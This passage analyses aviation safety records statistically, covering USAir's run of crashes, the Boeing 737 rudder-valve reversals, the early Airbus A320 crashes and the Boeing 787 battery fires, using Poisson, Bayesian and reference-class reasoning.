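| September 1994 | Near Pittsburgh | Boeing 737 | Rolled and dived during the approach |

Three days after the Pittsburgh crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña said that USAir had been complying with federal rules and that he would fly on the airline himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transportation Secretary Defends USAir Safety Record*.

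A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Roanoke Times (1994), was less reassuring. It drew on thousands of pages of safety records and court files, and found that USAir aircraft had left the gate without enough fuel nine times since the airline dropped two refuelling checks 16 months earlier. In one case the pilots radioed that they had engine trouble, which hid the fuel shortage. An FAA team had found more than 40 deficiencies in flight operations and pilot training in 1993. USAir was also more than $2 billion in debt, and some employees felt pressure to keep aircraft flying.

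The NTSB had found pilot errors in both LaGuardia crashes. Jim Burnett, a former NTSB chairman, thought poor training and cockpit discipline might connect three of the five accidents. He had wanted the NTSB to name USAir as a contributing factor in the 1989 crash, but the other members thought the evidence was too weak.

USAir's general counsel, James Lloyd, replied that anyone who scrutinized an airline with millions of flights and 45,000 employees would find irregularities. He had a point, as the DC-10 inspections after the Chicago crash had shown. The FAA had been watching USAir more closely since 1992, partly because of its crashes.

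One finding did come with a base rate. FAA inspectors reported at the end of 1989 that USAir had failed only 15 pilots in 1,700 evaluations. Safety experts said this was less than half the industry's rate, which suggests that USAir's tests were too easy. Closer scrutiny of the airline cannot explain the difference.

It is also doubtful that lapses of this general kind predict crashes. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested the idea in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). Among major US airlines in 1990–1996, those with more non-fatal incidents had slightly lower death risks, with a correlation of −0.10. For serious accidents the correlation was −0.34. With so few airlines, the negative correlations may be due to chance, but the data don't support the view that airlines with more incidents have higher death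 risks. The result concerns unrelated lapses, not precursors such as the DC-10 door that opened over Windsor.

### How surprising were five crashes?

Barnett and Wang studied the "trunklines", the US airlines that had national networks when Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978. From 1987 to 1996, the trunklines made 44.7 million domestic flights and had 15 accidents in which passengers died. USAir made 8.6 million of those flights, or 19%.

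At that pace USAir made about 4.3 million flights in five years. At the trunklines' average accident rate, the expected number of fatal accidents was 1.44, and the Poisson probability of five or more was 1.6%. Leaving USAir's five crashes out of the average lowers that probability to about 0.8%.

But people singled out USAir only after its crashes, and a similar run at Delta or United would have drawn the same attention. The same calculation for each of the seven trunklines still flying in 1996 gives a chance of about 5% that at least one would have five or more fatal accidents in those five years. People also chose the five-year period afterwards, and it starts and ends with a crash. The chance is higher still if any five-year stretch of the decade would have attracted attention.

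| What chance would have to produce, if all trunklines were equally safe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Five or more fatal accidents at USAir in one chosen five-year period | 1.6% |
| The same at any of the seven trunklines | 5% |
| Five or more at USAir in any five-year stretch of 1987–1996 | 6% |
| The same at any of the seven trunklines | 18% |

Barnett and Wang instead assigned the 15 accidents to airlines at random, in proportion to their flights, and weighted each accident by the share of passengers killed. The worst-hit airline did as badly as USAir about 11% of the time. They concluded that there was no statistically significant evidence that USAir was less safe than the others. Their USAir figures cover ten years and include subsidiaries that it absorbed, so they do not match the five crashes exactly.

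They added that USAir's death risk was about five times that of the other trunklines in 1987–1996 but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. A reversal like that looks more like luck than a lasting fault. But USAir was a small regional carrier until it bought two other airlines in 1987, so its earlier record is that of a rather different company, which weakens the argument.

With only 15 accidents, a significance test can detect only a very large difference between airlines, so a non-significant result does not show that they were equally safe. Bayes' rule handles such sparse data better. Suppose that, before the crashes, there was an even chance that one of the seven trunklines had three times the normal accident rate, and that each airline was equally likely to be that one. USAir's prior probability is then 1 in 14. Five crashes where 1.44 were expected are about 14 times as likely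 at the tripled rate as at the normal rate, which raises the probability to about 51%. This is an overestimate, because the five-year period starts and ends with a crash.

USAir then had no passenger deaths from 1997 to February 2000. If it flew as often as before, an average trunkline would have had about a 40% chance of going that long without a passenger death, and one with triple the average rate about a 6% chance. This lowers the probability of a fault to about 14%, assuming USAir had not improved in the meantime.

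### A valve that could work backwards

Investigators of the 1991 crash at Colorado Springs had suspected the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that swings an aircraft's nose left or right. Pilots had reported unexplained rudder movements on that aircraft twice in its last week. But the wind was strong and gusty, and the flight recorder recorded only five kinds of data. In December 1992 the NTSB could not decide whether the cause was a control malfunction or a rotor, a rolling mass of air formed by the mountains.

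Hydraulic pressure moves the 737's rudder, and one valve controls the flow of fluid. The valve has two metal slides, one inside the other, in a housing. A gentle push on a pedal moves only the inner slide, while a fast push also moves the outer one. If the outer slide sticks to the housing away from its neutral position and the inner slide then travels too far, the fluid openings misalign, and a pilot who presses the right pedal gets full left rudder. The rudder seems jammed to the pilot, and pressing harder only holds it there, as the FAA's *Boeing Model 737-3B7* explains.

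In July 1992, a United captain in Chicago moved the rudder pedals faster than usual during a pre-flight check, and the left one jammed. Tests showed that the valve could reverse the rudder. In March 1994, six months before the Pittsburgh crash, an FAA airworthiness directive took effect that required leak tests until airlines fitted a new unit. The fault found in 1992 worked slightly differently, however, and measurements showed that the valve from flight 585 could not have reversed in that way. This seemed to rule out the rudder as the cause of the Colorado Springs crash, but it excluded only the one mechanism that engineers knew about.

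NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999) gives another reason for suspicion. Boeing knew of 187 reports of 737s yawing or rolling unexpectedly between 1990 and the Pittsburgh crash. McDonnell Douglas's DC-9 and MD-80 had three such reports in 75 million flight hours, and the Airbus A320 had one in 4 million. Even averaged over all 92 million hours the 737 had flown by 1999, its rate is about 50 times that of the DC-9 and MD-80. The true gap is uncertain because reporting was mostly voluntary and the makers may have counted differently. Many of the 737 reports also had a milder cause, a fault in the yaw damper, which makes small automatic rudder corrections.

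The press had found similar evidence. The Seattle Times' *The 737's Rudder-Control Concerns* (1995) described pilots who regained control only after switching off the yaw damper. Its reporter Byron Acohido later won a Pulitzer Prize for work that included the 737 investigation. Another newspaper had investigated the airline rather than the aircraft, and both had found many problems.

### Tests, and a crew that survived

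Boeing thought the wake had startled one of the Pittsburgh pilots, who then pushed the wrong pedal. In 1995 it persuaded the NTSB to fly a 737 behind a 727 to test the wake's effect, according to The Seattle Times' *Safety agencies struggle over 737* (1996). The flights did not support Boeing's theory, and they revealed an error in its advice to pilots. Boeing had always said a pilot could correct a full rudder deflection by turning the control wheel the other way, even at 160 knots. With the wing flaps set as they were on flight 427, this stopped working once the aircraft slowed to about 190 knots, the speed at which flight 427 had been flying. Boeing had built its mistaken figure into its simulators, where even the NTSB's chairman, who was not a pilot, had recovered easily.

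On 9 June 1996 an Eastwind Airlines 737 with 53 people aboard swung and rolled hard as it approached Richmond, Virginia. Captain Brian Bishop regained control and landed. For the first time investigators had an intact aircraft and a pilot who could describe the upset. Boeing found a badly adjusted yaw damper and suggested that Bishop had overreacted to it. When a Boeing test pilot recreated the fault in flight with Bishop aboard, Bishop said the original force had been ten times as strong and the pedal had locked.

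That August, engineers took a rudder unit containing the valve from flight 427, chilled it to −40°F and fed it hot, dirty fluid, and it stuck. Boeing blamed the chilling method and repeated the test in its own laboratory in October, but the unit stuck again. Boeing then argued that a valve would never get so cold in service.

### What the NTSB concluded, and why Boeing disagreed

By the end, all parties accepted that the rudder of flight 427 had gone fully left, but they disagreed about whether the valve or a pilot had moved it. Boeing said in its submission that a metal chip large enough to jam the valve would have left marks, and the valve had none. It called a pilot's mistake "plausible" but conceded that there was no conclusive evidence for one. The FAA's *Submission of Federal Aviation Administration* similarly said that any finding of a rudder reversal needed conclusive evidence.

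Boeing's test is good evidence against a jam caused by a chip, but much weaker evidence against one caused by heat, which need not leave a mark. The pilot theory was also difficult to accept, because a pilot would have had to hold full left rudder for more than 20 seconds while the aircraft rolled left. The NTSB judged that its simulations and its study of the pilots' voices fitted a rudder reversal better than the pilot theory.

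In March 1999 the NTSB found that a rudder reversal was the most likely cause of the Pittsburgh crash, and that reversals had most likely also occurred at Colorado Springs and Richmond. In 2001 it revised its report on the Colorado Springs crash, United 585, accordingly.

The three cases were stronger evidence of a rudder fault together than separately. Boeing had a different explanation for each: a wind rotor, a startled pilot and a badly adjusted yaw damper. Suppose, using invented figures, that each upset was three times as likely if 737 rudders could reverse as if they could not. One upset would raise a 10% prior probability that they could reverse to 25%, and three independent upsets would raise it to 75%. The sample has some selection bias, because the NTSB reviewed more than 100 events and Eastwind stood out for its resemblance to the crashes, but nobody had to search for the two crashes.

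The FAA never accepted that the cause had been proved, but it acted as if the risk were real. It ordered new valves in 1997. In 1999 the NTSB said the new valves should prevent the reversal, but that other rudder failures could still be catastrophic. It asked for a system with reliable backup. In 2002 the FAA gave airlines six years to fit a redesigned system with two separate power units instead of one.

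Better flight recorders could have settled the argument sooner. In February 1995 the NTSB asked for the recorders on 737s to be upgraded by the end of that year, but the FAA gave airlines until August 2001.

Accident rates could not have revealed this fault. The two crashes occurred over 92 million flight hours, or one per 46 million hours, and the 737's overall record was better than average.

### Airline, type or maker?

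A reference class is the group whose record is used to estimate a probability, and any flight belongs to many such groups. By Barnett and Wang's figures, the risk of death on a USAir flight in 1987–1996 was 1 in 2.5 million based on USAir's own record, and 1 in 6.5 million based on the record of all the trunklines. One could equally use the record of 737s, Boeing aircraft or flights into Pittsburgh. Barnett has argued that the route matters more than the airline, telling an INFORMS conference in 1999 that differences in safety records "wither away" when two airlines compete on the same route.

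Ladkin (1997), in *To Drive or To Fly*, illustrates the difficulty with two invented airlines. One has killed 1 passenger in 50,000 over ten years and the other 1 in 200,000, for a combined rate of 1 in 100,000. A customer whose travel agent always books one or the other has two different risks for the same flight. Ladkin concludes that these numbers depend on what the customer knows, so they cannot be objective facts about the flight.

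The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are long-run frequencies, discussed this problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) and advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The advice is sensible but does not settle cases like this one, because "USAir flights" and "737 flights" overlap without either containing the other, and "USAir 737 flights" has too few accidents to give a reliable rate.

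Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that accounts of probability other than frequentism either face the problem in some form or avoid it by giving little guidance on which probabilities one ought to have. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, a flight has no single risk of crashing, only a risk given that it is with USAir, or given that it is on a 737. A Bayesian still has to decide what to condition on, and that decision shapes the prior.

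In September 1994, an observer could not have determined from statistics alone whether to count the Pittsburgh crash against USAir or against the 737. It was reasonable to raise the probability of a fault in both. The mechanism of the failure pointed to the 737, because every 737 had the same kind of valve, whichever airline flew it. The NTSB also found that USAir had maintained and operated the aircraft according to the rules.

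Without the two rudder crashes, the trunklines had 13 fatal accidents, and USAir had four in its five years, against 1.25 expected. The probability of four or more by chance is about 4%, up from 1.6% with the rudder crashes included. The likelihood ratio for a tripled accident rate falls from about 14 to about 7. With the same prior of 1 in 14, the probability of a fault at USAir falls from 51% to about 34%, and the quiet years that followed lower it further.

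Blaming Boeing for the other crashes would be no more accurate. Three of USAir's five accidents involved 737s, but only the Pittsburgh crash is evidence of a rudder valve defect.

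## The early Airbus A320 crashes, 1988 to 1993

The Airbus A320 had its first three fatal crashes within four years of entering service in 1988, and a fourth in 1993, whereas the 737 had been in service for more than twenty years when investigators began to suspect its rudder. The A320 was the first airliner whose computers both carried out the pilots' commands and kept the pilots from exceeding set limits, such as the angle at which the wing stalls. Critics who distrusted the design took each crash as confirmation of their doubts. But after 1993 nobody aboard an A320 died in a crash until August 2000, and the type's lifetime safety record is now among the best.

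### Four crashes

On 26 June 1988 an Air France A320 carrying 136 people made a low pass at an air show at Habsheim, in eastern France. The captain, Michel Asseline, had planned to pass at 100 feet, but the aircraft sank to about 30 feet with its engines idling. He applied full power too late to clear the trees beyond the runway, and three passengers died. French investigators found that the engines and controls had worked normally, but Asseline said that the engines had responded slowly and that the computers had kept him from raising the nose.

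On 14 February 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in good weather, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. The pilot in the left seat was making the first of ten check flights needed to qualify as captain, according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-231*. The crew had left the aircraft in "idle/open descent", a mode that keeps the engines at idle and holds speed by lowering the nose. If a pilot keeps the nose up to stay on the approach path, the aircraft slows and the engines stay at idle until a last-resort protection adds power. The Indian court of inquiry blamed the pilots for not switching to the mode in which the engines hold the speed. The FAA's *Indian Airlines Flt 605 A320 VT-EPN Accident Report* (2022) reproduces the court's finding that full power nine seconds before the first impact would have prevented the crash.

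The crash at Mont Sainte-Odile, near Strasbourg, is the most informative of the four. On the night of 20 January 1992 an Air Inter A320 started its approach in cloud and descended at 3,300 feet per minute. It hit the mountain about 45 seconds later, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The normal descent rate there was about 800 feet per minute, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*.

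The same knob and display window on the autopilot panel set either a descent angle in degrees or a vertical speed in feet per minute, depending on the mode. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and one of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The crew had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees, and investigators thought it quite probable that the pilots had either left the autopilot in the wrong mode or entered the wrong value. They could not prove this, and they did not rule out a fault in the control panel, though they considered it very improbable, according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*. The two pilots had never flown together before, communicated badly and left out required calls.

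On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw, hit an earth bank and burned. Two of the 70 people on board died. The crew had added speed for an expected crosswind, but the wind had shifted to a tailwind. The A320's computers blocked the wing spoilers and reverse thrust until they sensed that the aircraft was firmly on the ground, which took about nine seconds after a light touchdown. Polish investigators blamed the crew's decisions and named the braking logic as a contributing factor. Airbus later reduced the wheel load that the computers required.

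### What the critics claimed

Before the first crash, some French pilots had already rejected the A320, which was designed for two pilots instead of three, and argued that it was unsafe. After Habsheim and a difficult first year of service, rumours spread about odd behaviour of the automatic systems, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). Australian Aviation's *Bangalore Airbus Accident Report* (1990) called the Bangalore crash the second accident of its kind, because at Habsheim too the engines had idled until the aircraft was too low to recover. Indian Airlines had to ground its other 14 A320s after the crash.

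Critics made two claims that need different evidence. The first was that the computers malfunctioned or overrode pilots who were acting correctly. None of the four investigations found a malfunction that caused a crash, which is strong evidence against this claim, although investigators could not quite rule one out at Mont Sainte-Odile. The second was that the cockpit made it too easy for competent pilots to misunderstand what the aircraft was doing. The crashes at Bangalore and Mont Sainte-Odile support this claim. A finding of pilot error does not refute it, because a confusing display causes accidents by leading pilots to make errors.

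The dispute may have led to deaths. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are about to fly into terrain. France did not require one, and the airline had rejected early versions in the 1970s because they gave too many false alarms. But the A320 already had the wiring, so the system would have been cheap to add. The Commission of Investigation suggested that Air Inter may have avoided treating the A320 differently from its other aircraft so as not to give the critics an argument.

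### The rate at the end of 1992

The Commission of Investigation, whose technical groups finished work in early 1993, put the A320's service at about 1.4 million flight hours. Figures in BAAA, an archive of air accidents, give an average flight of 53 minutes for the crashed Air Inter aircraft and 74 minutes for the crashed Indian Airlines one. At those averages, the type had made between 1.1 and 1.6 million flights, and its three fatal crashes amount to 1.9 to 2.6 per million flights. If some of the hours date from 1993, the rate at the end of 1992 was higher.

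The table uses 1.4 million flights as a middle figure. The lifetime numbers come from Boeing's 2026 summary, which lists 14 fatal hull losses for the original A320 family and gives rates that imply about 190 million departures.

| Period | Fatal crashes | Flights | Crashes per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 1992 | 3 | about 1.4 million | 2.1 |
| 1993 to 2025 | 11 | about 189 million | 0.06 |
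| Whole life | 14 | about 190 million | 0.07 |

The early rate is about 30 times the lifetime rate. Counting Habsheim is debatable, since the crash happened during an air-show flypast and Airbus leaves demonstration flights out of its own statistics. Without Habsheim, the early rate is 1.4 per million, still 20 times the lifetime rate.

### Why the rate fell

Part of the fall is due to chance, because the numbers are small. Nine other types in Boeing's summary entered service in the 1980s, and their lifetime rates average 0.56 fatal hull losses per million departures, ranging from 0.13 for the Boeing 767 to 1.89 for the Airbus A310. At a rate of 0.56, a new type would have three or more fatal crashes in its first 1.4 million flights about 5% of the time. The summary covers more than 30 types, and if they all had that rate, the chance that at least one would start so badly would be about three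 in four.

People notice the type with the worst start, and a type with the worst start has usually been unlucky as well as, perhaps, flawed. Its measured rate will then tend to fall through regression to the mean, as airports' rates do after an unlucky year. The gamma-Poisson formula estimates the size of this effect. The nine types' rates vary about as much as a gamma distribution with a = 1, and an average of 0.56 then makes b about 1.8 million flights. The best estimate of the A320's underlying early rate is (1 + 3) / (1.8 + 1.4), or 1.25 per million, rather than 2.1. (This is a calculation in hindsight, because the nine types' lifetime records were not available in 1992.)

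Luck is very unlikely to explain the rest, so the A320 almost certainly became safer. If its risk had stayed the same throughout its life, the chance that three or more of its 14 fatal crashes would fall in the first 1.4 million of its 190 million flights would be about 1 in 7,000. Allowing for 30 aircraft types that might have drawn attention in the same way raises that chance to about 1 in 240.

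Flying in general also became safer. Barnett found that the risk halves every decade, so it would fall to about a quarter over the two decades or so between the early crashes and the typical later A320 flight. That would reduce the A320's early rate of 1.25 per million to about 0.3. The actual later rate is 0.06, lower by a further factor of about five. With only three early crashes, that factor could plausibly be anything from two to ten. The split between general improvement and the A320's own is also rough, because the A320's good record is part of the general improvement.

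Pilots' inexperience with the A320 is one possible explanation for the remainder. The two pilots at Mont Sainte-Odile had 162 and 61 hours on the aircraft, and BAAA lists 212 and 68 hours for the pair at Bangalore. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because crews like these must have flown a large share of all flights in a quickly growing fleet, including those that landed safely. The captain at Mont Sainte-Odile had flown 112 hours in the previous 90 days, and at that pace a pilot needs more than five months to reach 200.

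Better evidence comes from the kinds of error pilots made. The Commission of Investigation found that pilots chose the wrong vertical mode more often during initial training, though a significant risk of error remained afterwards. It thought Air Inter's course was among the best in the world but spent too much time on system failures and too little on ordinary use, because the serious problems with this generation of aircraft came mostly from misusing systems that worked. Learning was also uneven. Air Inter's first A320 pilots were volunteers, but from mid-1991 the airline also converted pilots from its retired Caravelles. Some of them struggled, and the airline increased their supervised flights from five to seven.

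There is also direct evidence of a design problem and its correction. After Mont Sainte-Odile, Airbus changed the display so that a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300", which nobody is likely to read as 3.3 degrees. The investigators had found at least two earlier incidents, in different countries, that were very similar to the suspected confusion. These were precursors, like the DC-10 door failure at Windsor, but nobody had connected them, and neither Airbus nor the certification authorities had known of them. At least one airline had already forbidden its crews to use the descent-angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training.

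The Commission of Investigation concluded that the mode controls did not fully meet the intent of the certification rules, which require designs that minimize crew errors. It traced the lapse to cockpit testing, in which authorities relied largely on the first impressions of test pilots, who know an aircraft better than airline crews do and make different mistakes. French prosecutors later brought charges over the autopilot's design, and a court acquitted Bernard Ziegler, Airbus's former chief engineer, as Flight International reported.

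The evidence supports all three explanations, but it does not show how much learning and correction each contributed, because they happened in the same years. The new display could not have prevented Habsheim or Bangalore, so it cannot explain the whole improvement. Comparing airlines that received their first A320s before the corrections with those that received them afterwards would help separate the two effects. If inexperience was the main problem, the later airlines should also have started badly.

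Published statistics are not much help with a type's early years. Airbus starts each generation's curve in the tenth year of service, so the first point for the A320's generation, in 1997, averages the early crashes with safer years. Boeing gives rates for young types, but they change a lot. The 737 MAX's fatal hull-loss rate fell from 0.41 to 0.27 per million between the 2025 and 2026 editions only because the type had flown more.

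### What an observer could have concluded in 1992

Suppose an observer at the end of 1992 gave a 10% prior probability to a systemic fault that tripled the A320's crash rate. At the average crash rate of the 1980s, the observer would expect 0.8 fatal crashes in 1.4 million flights without the fault and 2.4 with it. Three crashes are 5.6 times as likely with the fault as without it, which raises the probability of a fault to about 38%. That would have justified a close look at the cockpit, but not the belief that the A320 was dangerous beyond repair. The findings at Mont Sainte-Odile would have raised the probability further.

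The A320's good record after 1993 does not refute its critics, because such a record would be likely whether the aircraft never had a serious fault or Airbus had fixed one. Only evidence from the investigations can distinguish between these explanations, and it suggests a real but limited fault in how the cockpit presented information.

### Which runs people remember

Choosing a prior by counting how many famous runs of failures involved a fault introduces hindsight selection, because the outcome affects which cases people remember. Runs that end with a discovered defect, such as those involving the DC-10's doors and the 737's rudder, lead to inquiries, lawsuits and books, while runs that simply stop lead to very few of these. Most runs on a list of famous cases would therefore involve a fault.

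As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 aircraft types or airlines have each had an alarming run of accidents, and a systemic fault caused 20 of those runs. If half of those 20 become famous, but only 1 in 20 of the other 80 do, then 10 of the 14 famous runs involve a systemic fault. Someone who looked only at the famous runs would estimate the probability of a fault at 71%, when the figure for all 100 is 20%. This inflates the odds tenfold because runs with a fault are ten times as likely to become famous.

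To avoid this, one would set a selection rule before looking at outcomes, such as including every type with three fatal crashes in its first 1.5 million flights, and then find out what investigators concluded about each. The A320 would qualify, but it would be hard to classify, because its classification would depend on whether systemic faults include misleading displays or only defects that make an aircraft fail by itself. With so few types in the sample, that decision could noticeably change the prior.

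## The Boeing 787 battery failures of 2013

The Boeing 787's battery failures were easier to judge than the A320's crashes. Before the 787 entered service in 2011, Boeing had given the FAA an estimate of how often a battery would fail, so observers could compare the failures with that estimate. Anyone judging the A320 in 1992 had to choose a comparison group after the crashes, and the choice affected the answer.

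On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston after the passengers and crew had left. A mechanic opened the rear electronics bay and found heavy smoke and two flames about three inches long. They came from the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Firefighters took about 80 minutes to remove the battery, and one suffered a minor burn. The airline had received the aircraft 18 days earlier.

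Nine days later an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing through 32,000 feet over Japan when its pilots saw a battery warning and smelled burning. They landed at Takamatsu, where the 137 people on board left by the emergency slides. Four passengers had minor injuries. The main battery, which serves as a backup for the flight systems, had failed. It was the same model as the one in Boston. The FAA grounded the 787 in the United States that day.

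### How one cell destroyed a battery

The battery had eight lithium-ion cells in an aluminium case. Each cell contained sheets of coated metal foil, positive and negative, rolled up with a thin plastic separator between them and soaked in a flammable liquid. If something breaches the separator, the sheets touch and a large current flows, heating the cell. The heat breaks down the liquid, which produces gas and more heat, until the cell swells and bursts its vent. Engineers call this self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure thermal runaway.

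The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) gives a likely sequence for the Takamatsu failure. The sixth cell short-circuited, swelled, melted the insulation around it and touched a metal bar that braced the cells. The bar was in contact with the case, and a ground wire connected the case to the aircraft's structure, so the cell could discharge through the metal. Electric arcs then heated the neighbouring cells until their separators melted.

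Investigators reproduced the failure by driving a nail into the sixth cell of a battery wired as it was on the aircraft. The inside of the cell reached 400°C immediately, and about half a minute later roughly 1,000 amps flowed through the ground wire. Three more cells then failed one after another. When investigators repeated the test without the ground wire, the damage stayed in one cell.

The ground wire is not the whole explanation, however. NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) describes a similar test in which the failure spread to every cell of an ungrounded battery at its maximum operating temperature of 158°F. Tests with a ground wire also produced weld marks between the sixth cell and the bar, which the Boston battery lacked.

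### The rule behind the promised rate

US airworthiness rule 14 CFR 25.1309 ties the permitted probability of a system failure to the harm it could do. The guidance Boeing used for the 787 sorts failures into four main classes.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Name for that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | Probable |
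| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Remote |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | Extremely remote |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | Extremely improbable |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the service life of all the aircraft of a type. At a rate of one failure per billion flight hours, 1,000 aircraft that each fly 100,000 hours would have an expected 0.1 failures in total.

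Manufacturers cannot confirm these rates by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10 million hours, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without one. Confirming the rate for a catastrophic failure would take about 3 billion. Manufacturers therefore calculate the rates from component data and from assumptions about what each failure leads to.

Boeing classed a battery that emitted smoke and fire as catastrophic, and one that vented gas or smoke without fire as hazardous. It concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and designed protections to make overcharging extremely improbable. It expected that a short circuit inside a cell would at most make that cell vent, and that this would happen about once in 10 million flight hours.

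The rate came from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 industrial cells of a similar design in service and knew of no failures among them. A record of no failures does not mean that the rate is zero, so the company calculated an upper limit. After T hours without a failure, the standard formula is

upper limit = −ln(1 − confidence) / T

This gives 0.92/T at 60% confidence, the level GS Yuasa used, and 3.0/T at 95%. Leaving aside GS Yuasa's correction for cell size, the industrial cells would have needed only about seven months of continuous use to support Boeing's figure for an eight-cell battery.

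### Two failures against the promise

The 787 fleet had flown just under 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. At Boeing's rate, the expected number of failures was 0.0052, and the Poisson probability of two or more was about 1 in 74,000. This result does not depend much on how one reads Boeing's claim.

| Assumed rate | Expected failures in 52,000 hours | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
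| 1 in 10 million hours per aircraft (Boeing's figure) | 0.0052 | 1 in 74,000 |
| The same rate for each of the aircraft's two batteries | 0.0104 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Boeing's figure recalculated at 95% confidence | 0.017 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 100 times Boeing's figure | 0.52 | 1 in 10 |

An aircraft has many systems with claimed failure rates, and people notice the one that fails. But even if the 787 had 1,000 claimed failure rates, all correct, the chance that at least one would look this wrong is only a little over 1%.

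Two failures can overturn a confident prior when the claimed failure rate is as low as Boeing's. Suppose an engineer was 99% sure that Boeing's rate was correct and gave a 1% probability to a rate 100 times higher. One failure is about 60 times as likely at the higher rate, so after Boston the engineer should have raised the probability of that rate to 38%. After Takamatsu, the two failures together were about 6,000 times as likely at the higher rate, and its probability rose to 98%.

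With only two failures, the true rate is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval runs from one failure in about 7,000 hours to one in about 215,000. Even the lower rate is nearly 50 times Boeing's estimate.

The count also doesn't help identify the cause. Debris in the cells, a bad charger or cold weather could each have produced one failure per 26,000 hours. If each would have produced that rate, the two failures are equally likely under every explanation, and the likelihood ratio between any two explanations is 1.

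### Where the estimate went wrong

The JTSB criticised GS Yuasa for using a 60% confidence level when 90% or 95% is usual. This choice accounted for only a small part of the error. Using 95% would have raised the claimed failure rate by a factor of 3.3, but the observed rate was about 400 times the claimed rate.

The choice of reference class mattered more. GS Yuasa's method is normal for parts that work under similar stresses, but the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing conditions in industrial use with those on an aircraft. Industrial cells are not exposed to repeated altitude changes, for example. The two cells also had different chemistries.

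The other mistake was about the consequences of a short circuit. Boeing concluded that one would stay inside a single cell, relying largely on a test from November 2006 in which GS Yuasa drove a nail into one cell of a pre-production battery. The cell smoked and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. The battery had no ground wire, was well below its maximum temperature, and was not the final design. Boeing's safety assessment of September 2009 did not state or defend the assumption, which made it hard for reviewers to challenge. The FAA accepted Boeing's proposal to leave a short-circuit test out of the certification programme.

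Two 787 batteries had failed during development. In November 2006 one caught fire while charging at Securaplane, another supplier, and investigators suspected an internal short circuit. In July 2009 one cell of another battery vented during a test of the electrical system, most likely after a short circuit caused by repeated deep discharging and fast recharging. Both batteries had been treated unusually, so they were not representative of batteries in airline service. But they were the 787's own batteries, whereas the failure rate had been estimated from a different product with no known failures. The second incident may have been falsely reassuring, because the damage did not spread. A Boeing representative cited it at an NTSB hearing as evidence that the company had tested thoroughly.

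### Grounded without a known cause

Four days after the Boston fire, the FAA announced a review of the 787's critical systems. After Takamatsu, the FAA (2013) required US operators to show that the batteries were safe before flying the aircraft again. This affected only United, which had six. All Nippon and Japan Airlines had already stopped flying their 24 aircraft, according to Scientific American's *Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Could Turn Boeing Dreamliner into a Nightmare*. Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, said he was "confident the 787 is safe".

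The FAA's grounding order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), did not specify a repair. It called for "modification of the battery system, or other actions", using a method that the agency would have to approve. A columnist for AIN, an aviation news publisher, thought the grounding was prudent but objected to using an airworthiness directive when there was no fix or inspection to order.

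The FAA had good reason to act before the cause was known. If each of those 30 aircraft flew ten hours a day, the observed rate would mean a failure about every three months, and the next one might happen far from an airport.

Investigators never found the cause of the short circuits, partly because the heat had destroyed the evidence inside the cells. At GS Yuasa's factory, the NTSB saw workers flattening the rolled sheets by hand, which left wrinkles, and welding close to open cells, which could scatter metal particles. The factory's scanners could not reliably detect either defect. The JTSB suspected that charging in the cold had left deposits of lithium metal that could pierce the separator, perhaps in combination with electrical disturbances.

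France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, disputed much of this. It pointed out that nobody had found stray metal in the Boston battery and that chemical analysis had not confirmed lithium deposits in the cells examined. It wanted the NTSB to list the unknown root cause among its findings. The BEA was not a disinterested critic, because its technical advisers included Thales, the French company that had designed the 787's power conversion system and hired GS Yuasa. But the NTSB acknowledged that it could not determine the precise cause.

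Some evidence points against a purely manufacturing fault. GS Yuasa told the JTSB that it made other large batteries in the same plant by the same methods and had received no reports of trouble. If wrinkles or debris were enough to cause a short circuit, some of those batteries should probably have failed too. This inference assumes that customers would have reported any failures.

In April 2013 the FAA approved a redesign that did not depend on knowing the cause. Boeing lowered the charging voltage and tightened the factory's tests to make a cell failure less likely, and added insulation to stop a failure from spreading. It also put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a titanium duct that carries heat and gas out of the aircraft, so that a failure is less likely to do harm whatever causes it. Boeing had relied on an analysis showing that a broken bearing on the MD-11 would do no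 harm, but on the 787 it added a barrier in case its analysis was wrong. Guidance for aircraft developers already suggested doing this when a mistaken assumption could be dangerous.

The enclosure was first tested in service on 14 January 2014, when a cell vented in the main battery of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita. The other seven cells kept their normal voltage, and the gas went overboard. The enclosure contained the failure, but it is less clear that the fix made cell failures rarer. By then the fleet had flown about 250,000 hours. If the failure rate had stayed constant, there would be about an 11% chance that at least two of the three failures came in the first 52,000 hours.

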